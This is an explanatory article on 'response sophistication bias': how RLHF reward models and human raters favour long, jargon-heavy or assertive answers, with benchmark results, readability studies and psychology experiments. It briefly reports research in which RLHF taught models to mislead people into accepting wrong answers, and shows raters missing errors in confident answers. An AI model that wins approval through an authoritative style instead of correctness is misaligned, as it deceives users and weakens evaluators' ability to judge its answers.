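# Why chat models trained on human preferences give elaborate, expert-sounding answers to simple questions

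## How preference training works and what makes an answer sophisticated

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text by predicting it one piece at a time. A developer first trains the model on a very large amount of text, mostly from the web, and then trains it further to answer questions. Much of this later training uses human preferences. People compare answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

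Assistants trained on human preferences often answer simple questions with longer explanations, more jargon or denser prose than needed. One explanation is that people who compare answers reward them for sounding expert as well as for being correct, and training passes this preference on to the assistant. This requires that raters favour the style, that a model trained to predict their judgments learns this preference, and that training the assistant with that model makes it use the style more. Response sophistication means how elaborate or expert an answer sounds. Response sophistication bias is a trained tendency to sound more elaborate or expert than the question needs, because the style itself earned reward.

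### From example answers to a trained assistant

A model that has had only its first training makes a poor assistant. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produces George W. Bush's name, then continues with an internet gambling law, a plant-breeding treaty and the calendar for 2009. A model with the full later training gives the name and the dates in office in two sentences. Compared with a raw model, later training makes answers shorter and more to the point. The complaint about elaborate answers is about its other effects.

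Most later preference-training methods grew out of one from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labelers. The labelers first wrote example answers, and the model learned to imitate these on about 13,000 prompts (the text a user types).

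Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a labeler ranked four to nine answers. A ranking of four answers gives six preference pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. Each pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label showing which one the labeler preferred. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a language model adapted to output a single number that stands in for human judgment of an answer to a prompt.

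The Bradley–Terry model ties the numbers to the choices. It is a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A, and σ converts any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, a difference of 1.0. Since σ(1.0) is about 0.73, the formula predicts that a labeler will choose A about 73% of the time. The prediction would be the same if both scores were ten points higher, because it depends only on the difference between them.

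Training adjusts the reward model to make the labelers' actual choices probable. The loss to minimise for each pair is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which in the example is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 1.31 if the labeler chose B. This loss doesn't depend on why the labeler made the choice, so style can affect the score. If longer answers win somewhat more often than shorter ones, for whatever reason, a reward model that adds a little for length will fit the data better, unless it already has a better predictor of the same wins.

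The last step is reinforcement learning. The model in training now goes by the name of policy, because one can see it as a probability distribution over possible answers. It writes answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No labeler judges these answers along the way. Since the reward model is only a stand-in, Ouyang and colleagues also charged the policy for straying from the model it started as. This charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The policy then maximises

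average r(answer) − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

where β sets how much straying costs. Lambert derives the policy that would strike the best balance: each answer's starting probability, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that everything sums to one. Take two answers that were equally likely at the start and whose scores differ by 0.6. With β at 0.5, the higher-scoring one ends up about 3.3 times as likely as the other. Real training only approximates this, but the formula makes one thing plain: the penalty limits how far the policy moves, and has no way of telling a 0.6 for accuracy from a 0.6 for polish.

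Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should use only a supplied text, the InstructGPT models made up information about half as often as GPT-3.

Developers have since added to the basic preference-training recipe. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. A language model prompted to compare or grade answers, called an LLM judge, can replace the human labeler. One well-known judging prompt that Lambert reprints lists depth and level of detail among the merits to consider, and a few lines later includes an instruction to disregard length. In verifiable-reward training, a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code or matching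 a known answer. The recipes for DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 each train around ten specialist models and then merge their skills into one model. Preference training is now one stage among many, though Lambert still describes it as the stage that is largely about style.

### Correctness, approval and score

"A good answer" can mean that the answer is correct, that a person approves of it, or that the reward model gives it a high score. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, give each of these its own symbol. R* is correctness. Experts typically need unlimited time to determine it, which is too expensive on a large scale. R^human is the approval of individual people, who usually judge under time pressure. R^train is the reward model's score, the cheap automatic substitute for approval that training uses. People take shortcuts and overlook subtle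 errors, and the score inherits these weaknesses because it imitates their approval.

A hurried reader may approve a wrong answer because it reads well, or mark down a correct one because it is curt. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" answer in a preference pair is often not correct, only better than the alternatives. Sometimes all the answers are wrong, and sometimes all are right. A competent model nearly always answers simple questions correctly, so most pairs for these questions will contain two correct answers, and the labels on those pairs can only reflect something other than correctness.

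It is easier to measure how closely the reward model's score follows labelers' approval. In the InstructGPT project, labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from 72% of the time, and those of other labelers 70% of the time. A reward model therefore predicts a labeler's choice about as well as a second labeler would. But an accuracy rate does not show whether the errors are random or consistently favor one kind of answer. Random errors largely cancel out over thousands of answers, but a bias towards elaborate answers would not, because every round of training pushes the policy further in the same direction.

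Ouyang and colleagues found what looks like a small case of this when they asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. The likely answer is that the pumpkin explodes. InstructGPT's answer began with a claim that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. It then listed the factors involved, including the distance between ball and pumpkin at impact, and gave some possibilities, the last of which was the pumpkin's total destruction. The researchers had told labelers to reward epistemic humility. They suspected that labelers may therefore have favoured answers that hedge, and that the reward model may have learned to give hedging itself a higher score. They did not test this explanation, and they chose the prompt to illustrate a fault they had already noticed, so it is little evidence of how common the fault was. The example still clearly illustrates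 how guidelines for raters could affect the way an assistant writes.

### What counts as sophisticated

Length, structure (lists, headings, bold type), jargon, complex or dense wording, and assertiveness can each make an answer sound elaborate or expert. Researchers study these qualities through style features, which are measurable properties of the writing such as word count or number of lists.

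An answer can easily have one of these components without another. A parent who explains in a dozen short sentences why the sky is blue gives a long answer in plain words, while "Rayleigh scattering" answers the same question in two words of jargon. The components can even conflict, as in the cannonball reply, which was long and sounded thorough but was tentative.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of examples based on a question about the health benefits of exercise. A language model rewrote plain answers to exaggerate one style feature at a time. Each answer and its rewrite form a counterfactual pair, meaning that they differ, as far as possible, only in that feature. In the example for structure, an eleven-word sentence naming three benefits becomes a twelve-word numbered list of the same three. In the example for jargon, a remark that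 exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and weight becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

Bharadwaj and colleagues' example for length changes more than length. The answer grows from ten words to 41, and it also gains some stiff vocabulary ("muscular fortification") and a new piece of advice, thirty minutes of activity a day. Changing one feature tends to change others. To reduce this problem, they also rewrote the plain version, so that quirks of the rewriting affect both answers in the pair.

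Whether these features reflect a bias or serve the reader depends on the question and on who is asking. A pharmacologist who asks how a drug works wants the technical terms, and anyone who asks for detail should get it. Some experimental evidence supports fitting the answer to the reader. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot tried to correct people's financial misconceptions with arguments pitched at their self-reported level of financial sophistication, well above it, or well below it. Matched arguments corrected misconceptions better than those that were too sophisticated or too simple.

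Basic RLHF trains towards the average preference of many labelers, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing between users who want different kinds of answer. Lambert gives this averaging as the reason RLHF tends to lengthen answers, since longer ones can seem more thorough or trustworthy to people judging quickly, even though not every user wants them. However, Lambert also argues that critics who dismiss RLHF as "just style" underrate how much style does to make information usable. One of the book's examples compares explanations of RLHF from two versions of the same model. The version with only imitation training writes four paragraphs of prose. The version with added preference training gives similar information at greater length, in numbered points under bold headings, even though it was trained with a variant of DPO meant to control length. A student revising for an exam might well prefer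 the second answer, but someone who wanted a quick definition would not, and the text alone is not enough to tell which of them the training served.

"Response sophistication bias" is a descriptive label for all this, not an established term. Researchers use narrower terms: length or verbosity bias, format or structure bias, jargon bias, and assertiveness. Lambert uses "chattiness" for length together with heavy formatting and emojis. Wen and colleagues use "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended", for a different problem in which a model has become better at convincing people it is right when it is wrong. Sycophancy, which adapts an answer to the user's views or self-image, is related to response sophistication bias but not part of it.

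### Four answers to one question

In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of the French model-comparison site Compar:IA, models that used more bold type, lists and headings also had higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. The formatting may have swayed voters, or stronger models may write better-organised answers that deserved their votes. Vote counts alone can't show which explanation is right. Testing them requires varying style while holding correctness fixed, and vice versa.

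The smallest test that does both needs four answers to a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?" The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | Answer | Invented score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, correct | Canberra. | 1.0 |
| Elaborate, correct | Australia's federal capital is Canberra, a purpose-built administrative centre and the seat of the bicameral Commonwealth Parliament. | 1.6 |
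| Plain, wrong | Sydney. | −0.5 |
| Elaborate, wrong | Australia's federal capital is Sydney, a major administrative centre and the seat of the bicameral Commonwealth Parliament. | 1.2 |

Elaboration adds 1.6 − 1.0 = 0.6 to correct answers and 1.2 − (−0.5) = 1.7 to wrong ones. Being correct adds 1.0 − (−0.5) = 1.5 in the plain style, but only 1.6 − 1.2 = 0.4 in the elaborate style. With these numbers, elaboration helps wrong answers more than correct ones and shrinks the advantage of being correct.

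The extra 0.6 might reflect a real benefit, since some readers may be glad to learn that Canberra was purpose-built, so it does not prove a bias by itself. Stronger evidence is that the elaborate wrong answer scores 1.2 while the plain correct one scores 1.0. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the wrong answer should win with probability σ(0.2), or about 55% of the time, even though no reader who wants to know the capital of Australia is better off being told Sydney.

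This reward model would still pass a test that compared only answers in the same style, because it ranks Canberra above Sydney in both styles. Its highest score also goes to a correct answer, so training would not push a policy that can name the capital toward the wrong one. The policy would learn to over-answer by saying Canberra at length, but it would not become less accurate. The larger danger is on questions the policy cannot answer correctly, where the same scores would add 1.7 to the reward for a wrong answer if it were elaborate.

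*RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, uses the same principle with three styles instead of two. It reports separate results for "Hard" pairs, in which the correct answer is plainer than the wrong one.

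## How far assistants over-answer simple questions

*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) presents YapBench, a benchmark for judging whether answers are too long. It pairs each of its 304 English prompts with a baseline, the shortest answer that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user.

Of the prompts, 126 ask for a single fact, such as the capital of Australia, and 118 ask for one line of code or a single command. The other 60 contain too little to act on (a row of dots, "help", the number 42), and their baselines are short acknowledgements or requests for clarification. The team trimmed each baseline until cutting more would have made it wrong or unclear. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about what was enough. The review was internal, so the baselines reflect the judgment of the benchmark's makers more than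 that of ordinary users.

### Counting the extra characters

The measure is excess length:

excess = max(0, L − B)

where L is the number of characters in the model's answer and B is the number in the baseline. Formatting symbols don't count. In one of Borisov and colleagues' examples, the question is the freezing point of water in Celsius and the baseline is "0". A wordier answer gives the temperature in Fahrenheit as well, specifies standard pressure, and notes that impurities can shift the freezing point. By their count it has 147 characters, so its excess is 147 − 1 = 146.

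A small excess is not a problem. The answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 37 characters, 29 more than "Canberra" alone, but few people would object to a complete sentence.

Borisov and colleagues took each model's median excess in each category and averaged the three medians. Their leaderboard has 76 entries, covering models available up to the end of 2025, and some models appear twice, with reasoning switched on and off. These are a few of the results, in characters:

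| Model | Overall | Too little to act on | Single fact | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (best) | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
| GLM-4.5 (worst) | 1,427.0 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The averages hide large differences between models and between types of prompt. GPT-5 was the tersest model on factual questions but wrote at length when the prompt was nearly empty. On the factual questions, the median excess was about 50 characters (roughly one sentence) or less for 20 of the 76 entries, and above 100 for 47. Over-answering simple questions is therefore common but far from universal, and some very capable models hardly do it.

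The evidence that assistants have become wordier since 2023 is thin, despite GPT-3.5 Turbo's first place. Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between release date and excess length was only 0.21, which could easily be chance in a sample of that size.

All these figures are for the visible answer. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning that the user may never see, and Borisov and colleagues excluded it wherever the provider reported it separately. Given only the prompt "1", Olmo 3.1 32B Think wrote several hundred words of reasoning about what the user might want, then an eight-word offer of help. Long reasoning adds delay and expense, but users don't have to read it, and it doesn't reliably lead to a long answer. Switching reasoning on barely changed Claude Opus 4.5's overall score, halved DeepSeek V3.2's from 426 to 215, and tripled Qwen-Plus's from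 267 to 800.

Developers have not generally asked for long answers to short questions. In the first version of its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that answers should be thorough but efficient, without redundant text. Anthropic used a published system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) to tell its Claude 3 models to be concise on very simple questions and thorough on complex ones. Borisov and colleagues ran every model without a system prompt, so their results describe behavior that comes from training. The same models may give shorter answers in a chat app that instructs them to be brief.

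### When extra context is welcome

Some people who ask a simple question want more than the bare answer. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that deserts are defined by dryness rather than heat. YapBench counts that whole explanation as excess, though anyone who expected "the Sahara" would need it to believe the answer.

Context can also help a reader catch a mistake. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered questions using a language model's output. When the output was wrong, they had an estimated 54% chance of answering correctly if it was of medium length, 25% if it was short and 31% if it was long. A short wrong answer probably gives the reader too little to check, while a long one may make the mistake harder to find.

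A benchmark can allow for this by using a more generous baseline. If YapBench's baseline for the freezing-point question were "0°C (32°F) at standard pressure", which has 31 characters, the wordy answer's excess would fall from 146 characters to 116. More generally, benchmark designers could collect a sufficient answer for each kind of person likely to ask, and count only the text beyond the longest one. With an allowance of a sentence or two, Claude Opus 4.5 would have no excess on most factual questions, while GLM-4.5's results would change little. Borisov and colleagues also plan a control set of tasks where detail is useful, such as teaching and step-by-step instructions. Without such a set, a model that gave very short answers to everything would look ideal.

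### Do longer answers cause mistakes?

Over-answering can make answers less accurate by adding errors that a shorter answer would have avoided. In a sample answer that Borisov and colleagues print, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly names Mercury as the smallest planet, which would have been enough, and gives its diameter as 4,879 km. It then wrongly adds that Pluto is larger, with a diameter of about 2,377 km.

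It is harder to establish whether elaboration also makes the main answer worse. Hakim (2026) argues in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* that it does, at least in large models. Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests: mathematical word problems, yes/no questions about a passage, and multiple-choice questions on easy science, common sense and more advanced science. On 115 of the problems, small models (up to 10 billion parameters) outperformed large ones (at least 70 billion) by an average of 28 percentage points.

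Hakim then gave those 115 problems to seven models under several prompts. One prompt asked for short answers, such as a mathematical solution in under 50 words. With this prompt, the four larger models' median answer shrank from 197 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 78, and their accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%. The three small models' accuracy fell by about 3 points. On the mathematical and advanced science problems, the larger models overtook the small ones. When asked for only the final answer, the larger models scored 61.7%, so some working still helped them.

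These effects are large, but the experiment's design can't show that length caused them. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them under the original prompts. Almost any new prompt will change which problems a model gets wrong, and in a set of mostly past failures, most changes will be improvements. The experiment also needed a third kind of prompt, reworded but without a request for brevity, and a run of the brief prompts on the other 1,370 problems.

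The brief prompts also changed the format. For multiple-choice questions, the original prompt supplied only the question, while the brief one asked for a letter and one sentence of explanation. A program then searched each answer for the chosen letter and marked the answer wrong if it found none. Answers were also cut off at 512 tokens, so a long solution could end before reaching its result. Hakim checked 200 random answers by hand and found that the program had read 98.5% of them correctly. However, the remaining misreadings would be concentrated in the problems on which large models do strangely badly. On the easy science questions in this set, the larger models started out 71 points behind, and overthinking alone seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

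Another reason for doubt is that Hakim lists one of the larger models, DeepSeek-67B, only in its base version. Base models tend to keep generating text whatever the question, like the Llama model in Lambert's example.

The gap stayed at about 24 points on the yes/no reading questions. Hakim takes this as a sign that reading questions need some elaboration, but this part of the experiment did not test brevity, because the original prompt already required a bare yes or no and the "brief" prompt allowed ten words, including a reason.

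Hakim's results show that large models can answer many of these problems correctly when given a suitable prompt. Hakim suggests that the models became wordy because their training rewarded thoroughness, but did not test this.

A cleaner test would randomly assign length and keep everything else the same. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) comes closer to this by randomly assigning an instruction to reason at greater length. The instruction lowered accuracy by an estimated 17.3 points on questions built to leave real uncertainty about the answer, but not on matched questions with definite answers. The effect was clear in three Qwen models and reversed in Phi-3.5. Since most simple questions have definite answers, these results only weakly support the idea that elaborating makes a model get them wrong.

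Short answers can also do harm, especially when the question contains a falsehood. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models questions based partly on satire and misleading posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if a particular party won the elections. When instructed in the system prompt to give short answers, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting the misinformation, by up to 20%. The question about France seems to need only the name of a country, but an adequate answer takes a sentence or two to explain that the story came from a satirical site.

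### Wordiness as a sign of uncertainty

People sometimes pad an answer when they are unsure of it. If models do something similar, over-answering may come more from uncertainty about the answer than from a preference for expert-sounding prose.

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, tested 14 models, all now old, for verbosity on five sets of questions whose correct answers were at most three words long. They told the models to be as concise as possible and counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. By this strict standard, 29% of GPT-4o's answers and 14% of Llama 3 70B's were verbose.

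The verbose answers were also worse. Zhang and colleagues measured what share of the correct answer's words appeared in each response. Verbose responses scored 12 points lower on average than concise ones, even though longer responses have more chances to include the right words. The researchers then measured uncertainty in four models, using the probabilities a model assigned to its own words or, for a closed model, the disagreement among repeated answers. They found that uncertainty rose with length in all four. They suggest that when no answer stands out, a model starts with a safe word, perhaps one repeated from the question, and must then write more to complete the sentence.

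These findings are correlations, and a hard question could make a model both wrong and wordy without either causing the other. The threshold for verbosity is also so low that "Pistacia has more species", a wrong answer to a question about two plant genera, counts as verbose. The measure therefore includes answers much shorter than the bulleted essays people complain about.

More recent work finds similar but weak links. *U-Space* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning was, at the median, 1.3 to 4.8 times as long when the final answer was wrong, depending on the test. The lengths for right and wrong answers overlapped so much that length was a poor guide to whether any single answer was right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones.

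Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the padding in answers to YapBench's factual questions, which are so easy that Borisov and colleagues saw no need to check whether the answers were correct. For example, a model that writes 300 extra characters about who discovered penicillin is unlikely to be uncertain that it was Alexander Fleming. Uncertainty may well explain some of the padding on hard questions.

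### Reading level

Length is only one component of sophistication. A common measure of how difficult the wording is, the Flesch–Kincaid grade, estimates the US school grade a reader needs to have reached:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Take two answers to the question of why salt melts ice. The plain one is "Salt water freezes at a lower point than plain water. So the ice melts." It has 14 words, 2 sentences and 18 syllables:

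0.39 × 7 + 11.8 × 1.29 − 15.59 ≈ 2.3

The elaborate one is "Sodium chloride depresses the equilibrium freezing point of water, thereby inducing a transition from the solid to the liquid phase." It has 20 words, 1 sentence and 38 syllables:

0.39 × 20 + 11.8 × 1.9 − 15.59 ≈ 14.6

The plain answer suits a seven- or eight-year-old, and the elaborate one a college student, though they convey much the same thing.

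The formula uses only sentence length and word length. The sentence "The ion flux drops" scores below first grade because its words are short, but few children could explain it. The formula also doesn't account for grammar, truth or total length, so a thousand easy sentences score the same as one. A calculator may also count a bulleted list without full stops as one long sentence.

Medical researchers have often applied such formulas to chatbots. *Quality and readability of chatbot responses to patient questions* (Whittaker and Sun, 2025) reviewed 42 studies containing 86 tests, mostly of versions of ChatGPT. The answers were below college reading level in only 10 of the tests, whereas the usual US recommendation for patient material is sixth grade (about age 11 to 12). Some newer studies find smaller gaps. In *Evaluation of Five Large Language Models for Parental Education in Pediatric Anesthesia*,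 the answers' average reading level ranged from grade 8.7 for ChatGPT to 12.5 for Perplexity.

Whittaker and Sun also gave GPT-4o six questions from the earlier studies and asked for answers at a sixth-grade reading level. On a related scale from 0 to 100, where higher means easier, the average rose from 28 to 75, and most answers came out at about seventh grade. The model could therefore write more plainly about medicine than it did by default. The test was small, and they did not check whether the easier answers were as good. In one of the studies they reviewed, adding "in simple terms" to the prompt improved readability but slightly lowered the quality score.

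A high reading level alone doesn't show that preference training rewarded difficult prose. A good medical answer may need long words. *Quantifying Readability in Chatbot-Generated Medical Texts Using Classical Linguistic Indices* (2026), a review of 140 studies, notes that most patient leaflets and hospital websites were already too difficult before chatbots existed. A model could have picked up the style from such texts during its initial training, before raters compared any of its answers.

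## Raters who miss errors in assertive and complex answers

Preference training strengthens a style the model learned in its first training only if raters reward that style. Raters might reward a confident or learned manner because they mistake it for accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) ran an early controlled test of this in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They suspected that people are more likely to believe a claim stated confidently as fact, and that complex language makes its source seem knowledgeable.

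### Changing the manner of an answer

Hosking and colleagues used five models, including Llama 2 13B Chat and two versions of Cohere's Command. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, product descriptions and how-to advice. Each model answered some prompts normally and others with one of four extra instructions, which the raters never saw. Two instructions varied assertiveness by telling the model to sound either cautious and uncertain, as if it barely knew the topic, or authoritative and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. The other two varied complexity by asking for either short words suitable for a child or the long words and technical terms of an expert.

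This produced 1,500 answers, and crowdworkers made 7,200 annotations on them, including quality checks. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked which of seven kinds of error each answer contained, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. The guidelines told the second group to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay was above £13 an hour, so the median worker spent less than three minutes checking each pair.

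If crowdworkers mark fewer errors in assertive answers, they may be biased, or those answers may contain fewer errors, since an instruction about tone can also change what a model claims. Hosking and colleagues therefore checked 300 answers for each kind of error themselves and used these "expert" marks to estimate the true error rate. Carelessness alone would make crowdworkers miss a similar share of the errors whatever the tone, so if they miss a larger share in assertive answers, assertiveness, or something that comes with it, is affecting their judgment.

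The results for factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, were:

| Instruction to the model | Marked wrong by crowdworkers | Marked wrong by experts | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 14 |

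### Assertive answers

Crowdworkers marked fewer answers wrong than experts did under every instruction, and the gap was widest for assertive answers. For every 100 answers that experts would have marked wrong, crowdworkers marked about 57 when the answers were cautious and about 9 when they were assertive. Crowdworkers judged the assertive answers the most accurate of the three levels of assertiveness, while experts judged them the least accurate. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the user's request, where the gap grew from 6 points for cautious answers to 17 for assertive ones.

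The expert percentages are consistent with a sample of about 60 answers per instruction, minus refusals, so 12.5% and 24.6% represent only about 6 and 14 wrong answers. That difference could be due to chance, so the assertive answers may not have contained more errors. The case for a bias doesn't depend on that, because the crowdworkers were right about the trend only if true errors fell by about two-thirds from the cautious answers to the assertive ones, which is very hard to reconcile with the expert counts.

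A more serious worry is that the experts were the researchers, who knew the hypothesis. They acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. If they looked a little harder for errors in confident answers than in hesitant ones, they would have widened the gap.

An earlier experiment in the same paper suggests how the bias could arise. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant. They also marked them as factually wrong more often, although the guidelines told them to judge facts regardless of the prompt. People seem to form a general impression of an answer and let it affect their judgment of specific faults. An assertive tone could work in the same way, by improving that impression.

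In a regression on 900 answers, refusing the request lowered people's overall quality scores the most, and factual errors lowered them much less. So even the errors that raters notice may be a weak signal for training.

### Complex answers

Complexity gave a different result. Crowdworkers marked factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple answers (5.1%) and complex ones (4.4%), while experts found fewer in the complex answers. In this sample, complexity was therefore partly a valid cue to accuracy, and a rater would have been right to trust the complex answers slightly more. The simple answers may have contained more errors because a model restricted to a child's vocabulary has to simplify some facts until they are wrong.

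However, the expert figures of 25.0% and 18.6% represent only about 15 and 11 wrong answers, and a difference of four could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude that there was no sign that complex language led crowdworkers to overlook factual errors.

Complexity may have led crowdworkers to overlook repetition. Experts found repetition in 15.2% of the complex answers, and crowdworkers found it in 3.2%. For simple answers, the figures were 1.7% and 0.3%. Long words may make it harder for raters to notice that two sentences make the same point, which would make them more likely to miss padding.

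### Two features that travel together

Each instruction changed both features. Crowdworkers also rated simple answers as less assertive, and cautious answers as less complex. This overlap probably did not produce the main result, because complexity by itself did not widen the gap between crowdworkers and experts. But because of the overlap, the experiment can't give a clean estimate of how much either feature matters.

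The cautious instruction also changed the content of the answers. Asked how to make sloe gin, Command 52B normally gave a recipe. When told to sound unsure, it answered that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong, and 24% were refusals, compared with 3.5% of normal answers. The experiment therefore tested the effect of tone together with these other differences. Counterfactual pairs like those of Bharadwaj and colleagues come closer to isolating tone because they rewrite a single answer.

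Across all the answers, overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with perceived assertiveness and 0.53 with perceived complexity. The wording of the assertiveness question partly explains the first correlation. Under the heading "Persuasiveness", raters scored how assertive and persuasive the answer was, and someone who thinks an answer is good will probably also call it persuasive. The hidden instructions give better evidence that raters reward both features, since asking for assertive or complex answers raised average quality scores slightly, and asking for cautious ones lowered them.

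Llama 2, the only model in the group trained with full RLHF, sounded more assertive than the others at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this finding as preliminary because the models also differed in size and training data.

### Needlessly long words

Many writers believe that complex writing impresses readers, and psychologists tested this long before chat assistants existed. In a poll of 110 Stanford undergraduates, 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity* (Oppenheimer, 2005) reports that poll and five experiments in which the strategy mostly had the opposite effect.

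In Oppenheimer's first experiment, 71 students each read an excerpt from an application to study English literature. Some read the original. Others read a version in which he had replaced every noun, verb and adjective, or every third one, with the longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. The students decided whether to admit the applicant and stated their confidence, which together gave a score from −7 to 7. The average was 0.67 for the originals, −0.17 for the moderately complex versions and −2.1 for the most complex ones.

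Replacing words by rule can make any text clumsy, so the students may have been marking down bad prose rather than long words. To test this, Oppenheimer took a sociology abstract full of long words and used a similar rule to replace them with shorter ones. On average, 85 students rated the author's intelligence at 4.80 out of 7 for the simplified version and 4.26 for the original, which suggests that mechanical replacement did not cause the earlier low ratings. In another experiment, 39 students read one of two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes. Students rated the author as more intelligent when they read the simpler translation, whether they knew he was Descartes (6.5 against 5.6) or not (4.7 against 4.0).

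Oppenheimer's explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which a reader takes in a text. Readers who struggle with a text take the difficulty as a sign that its author is less intelligent. In a test with 51 students, a hard-to-read font also lowered the author's rated intelligence, from 4.50 to 4.04. But the effect reversed when the cause of the difficulty was obvious. In another experiment, 27 students read either a normal copy or a faint, streaky one from a printer low on toner. Those with the faint copy rated the author as more intelligent (5.0 against 4.0), apparently because they overcorrected for the bad printing.

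No single experiment here is strong evidence. The samples were small, all the participants were students at one university, and several results were close to the threshold for statistical significance. The paper reports the effect of complexity in the first experiment as significant at the 5% level, but the F statistic it prints, 2.46, corresponds to a probability of about 9% by the standard calculation. The agreement between three quite different kinds of text is more convincing. Oppenheimer also limits the claim to needless complexity. A long word may be the most precise one, and specialists may read jargon easily or take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

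### Irrelevant neuroscience

Other experiments found that scholarly-sounding material can impress readers. Weisberg and four colleagues (2008) gave people descriptions of psychological findings and asked them to rate an explanation of each. Good explanations gave a reason for the finding, and bad ones merely restated it. Half of the explanations also included neuroscience that was irrelevant to the argument. Quality and style therefore varied separately, as in the four answers about Canberra.

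One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. The added neuroscience was a claim, based on brain scans, that "frontal lobe brain circuitry" was responsible. All three groups tested (81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts) preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to novices and students, but not to experts. Experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

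In 2014 it was unclear whether this effect was real. Scurich and Shniderman (2014), in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*, wrote that most attempts to replicate it and a related finding about brain images had failed. In their own experiments, people found neuroscience persuasive when its conclusions agreed with what they already believed. Later results were more favourable. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) tested 385 students in four experiments. In the first, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations. Adding brain pictures did not raise ratings further.

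*Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) includes a preregistered online version with 430 people, from those without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. Unlike in the 2008 study, there was no clear sign that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small difference given that the bad ones explained nothing.

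In a classroom exercise from the same paper, with 887 biology and biochemistry students, adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of a good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 on a scale from −2 to 2. The students all rated versions of the item about overestimating what others know. Ratings in the online study varied about as much between items as between good and bad explanations, so the classroom result may not apply to other items. Väth and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, which found a small but reliable effect of neuroscience on laypeople.

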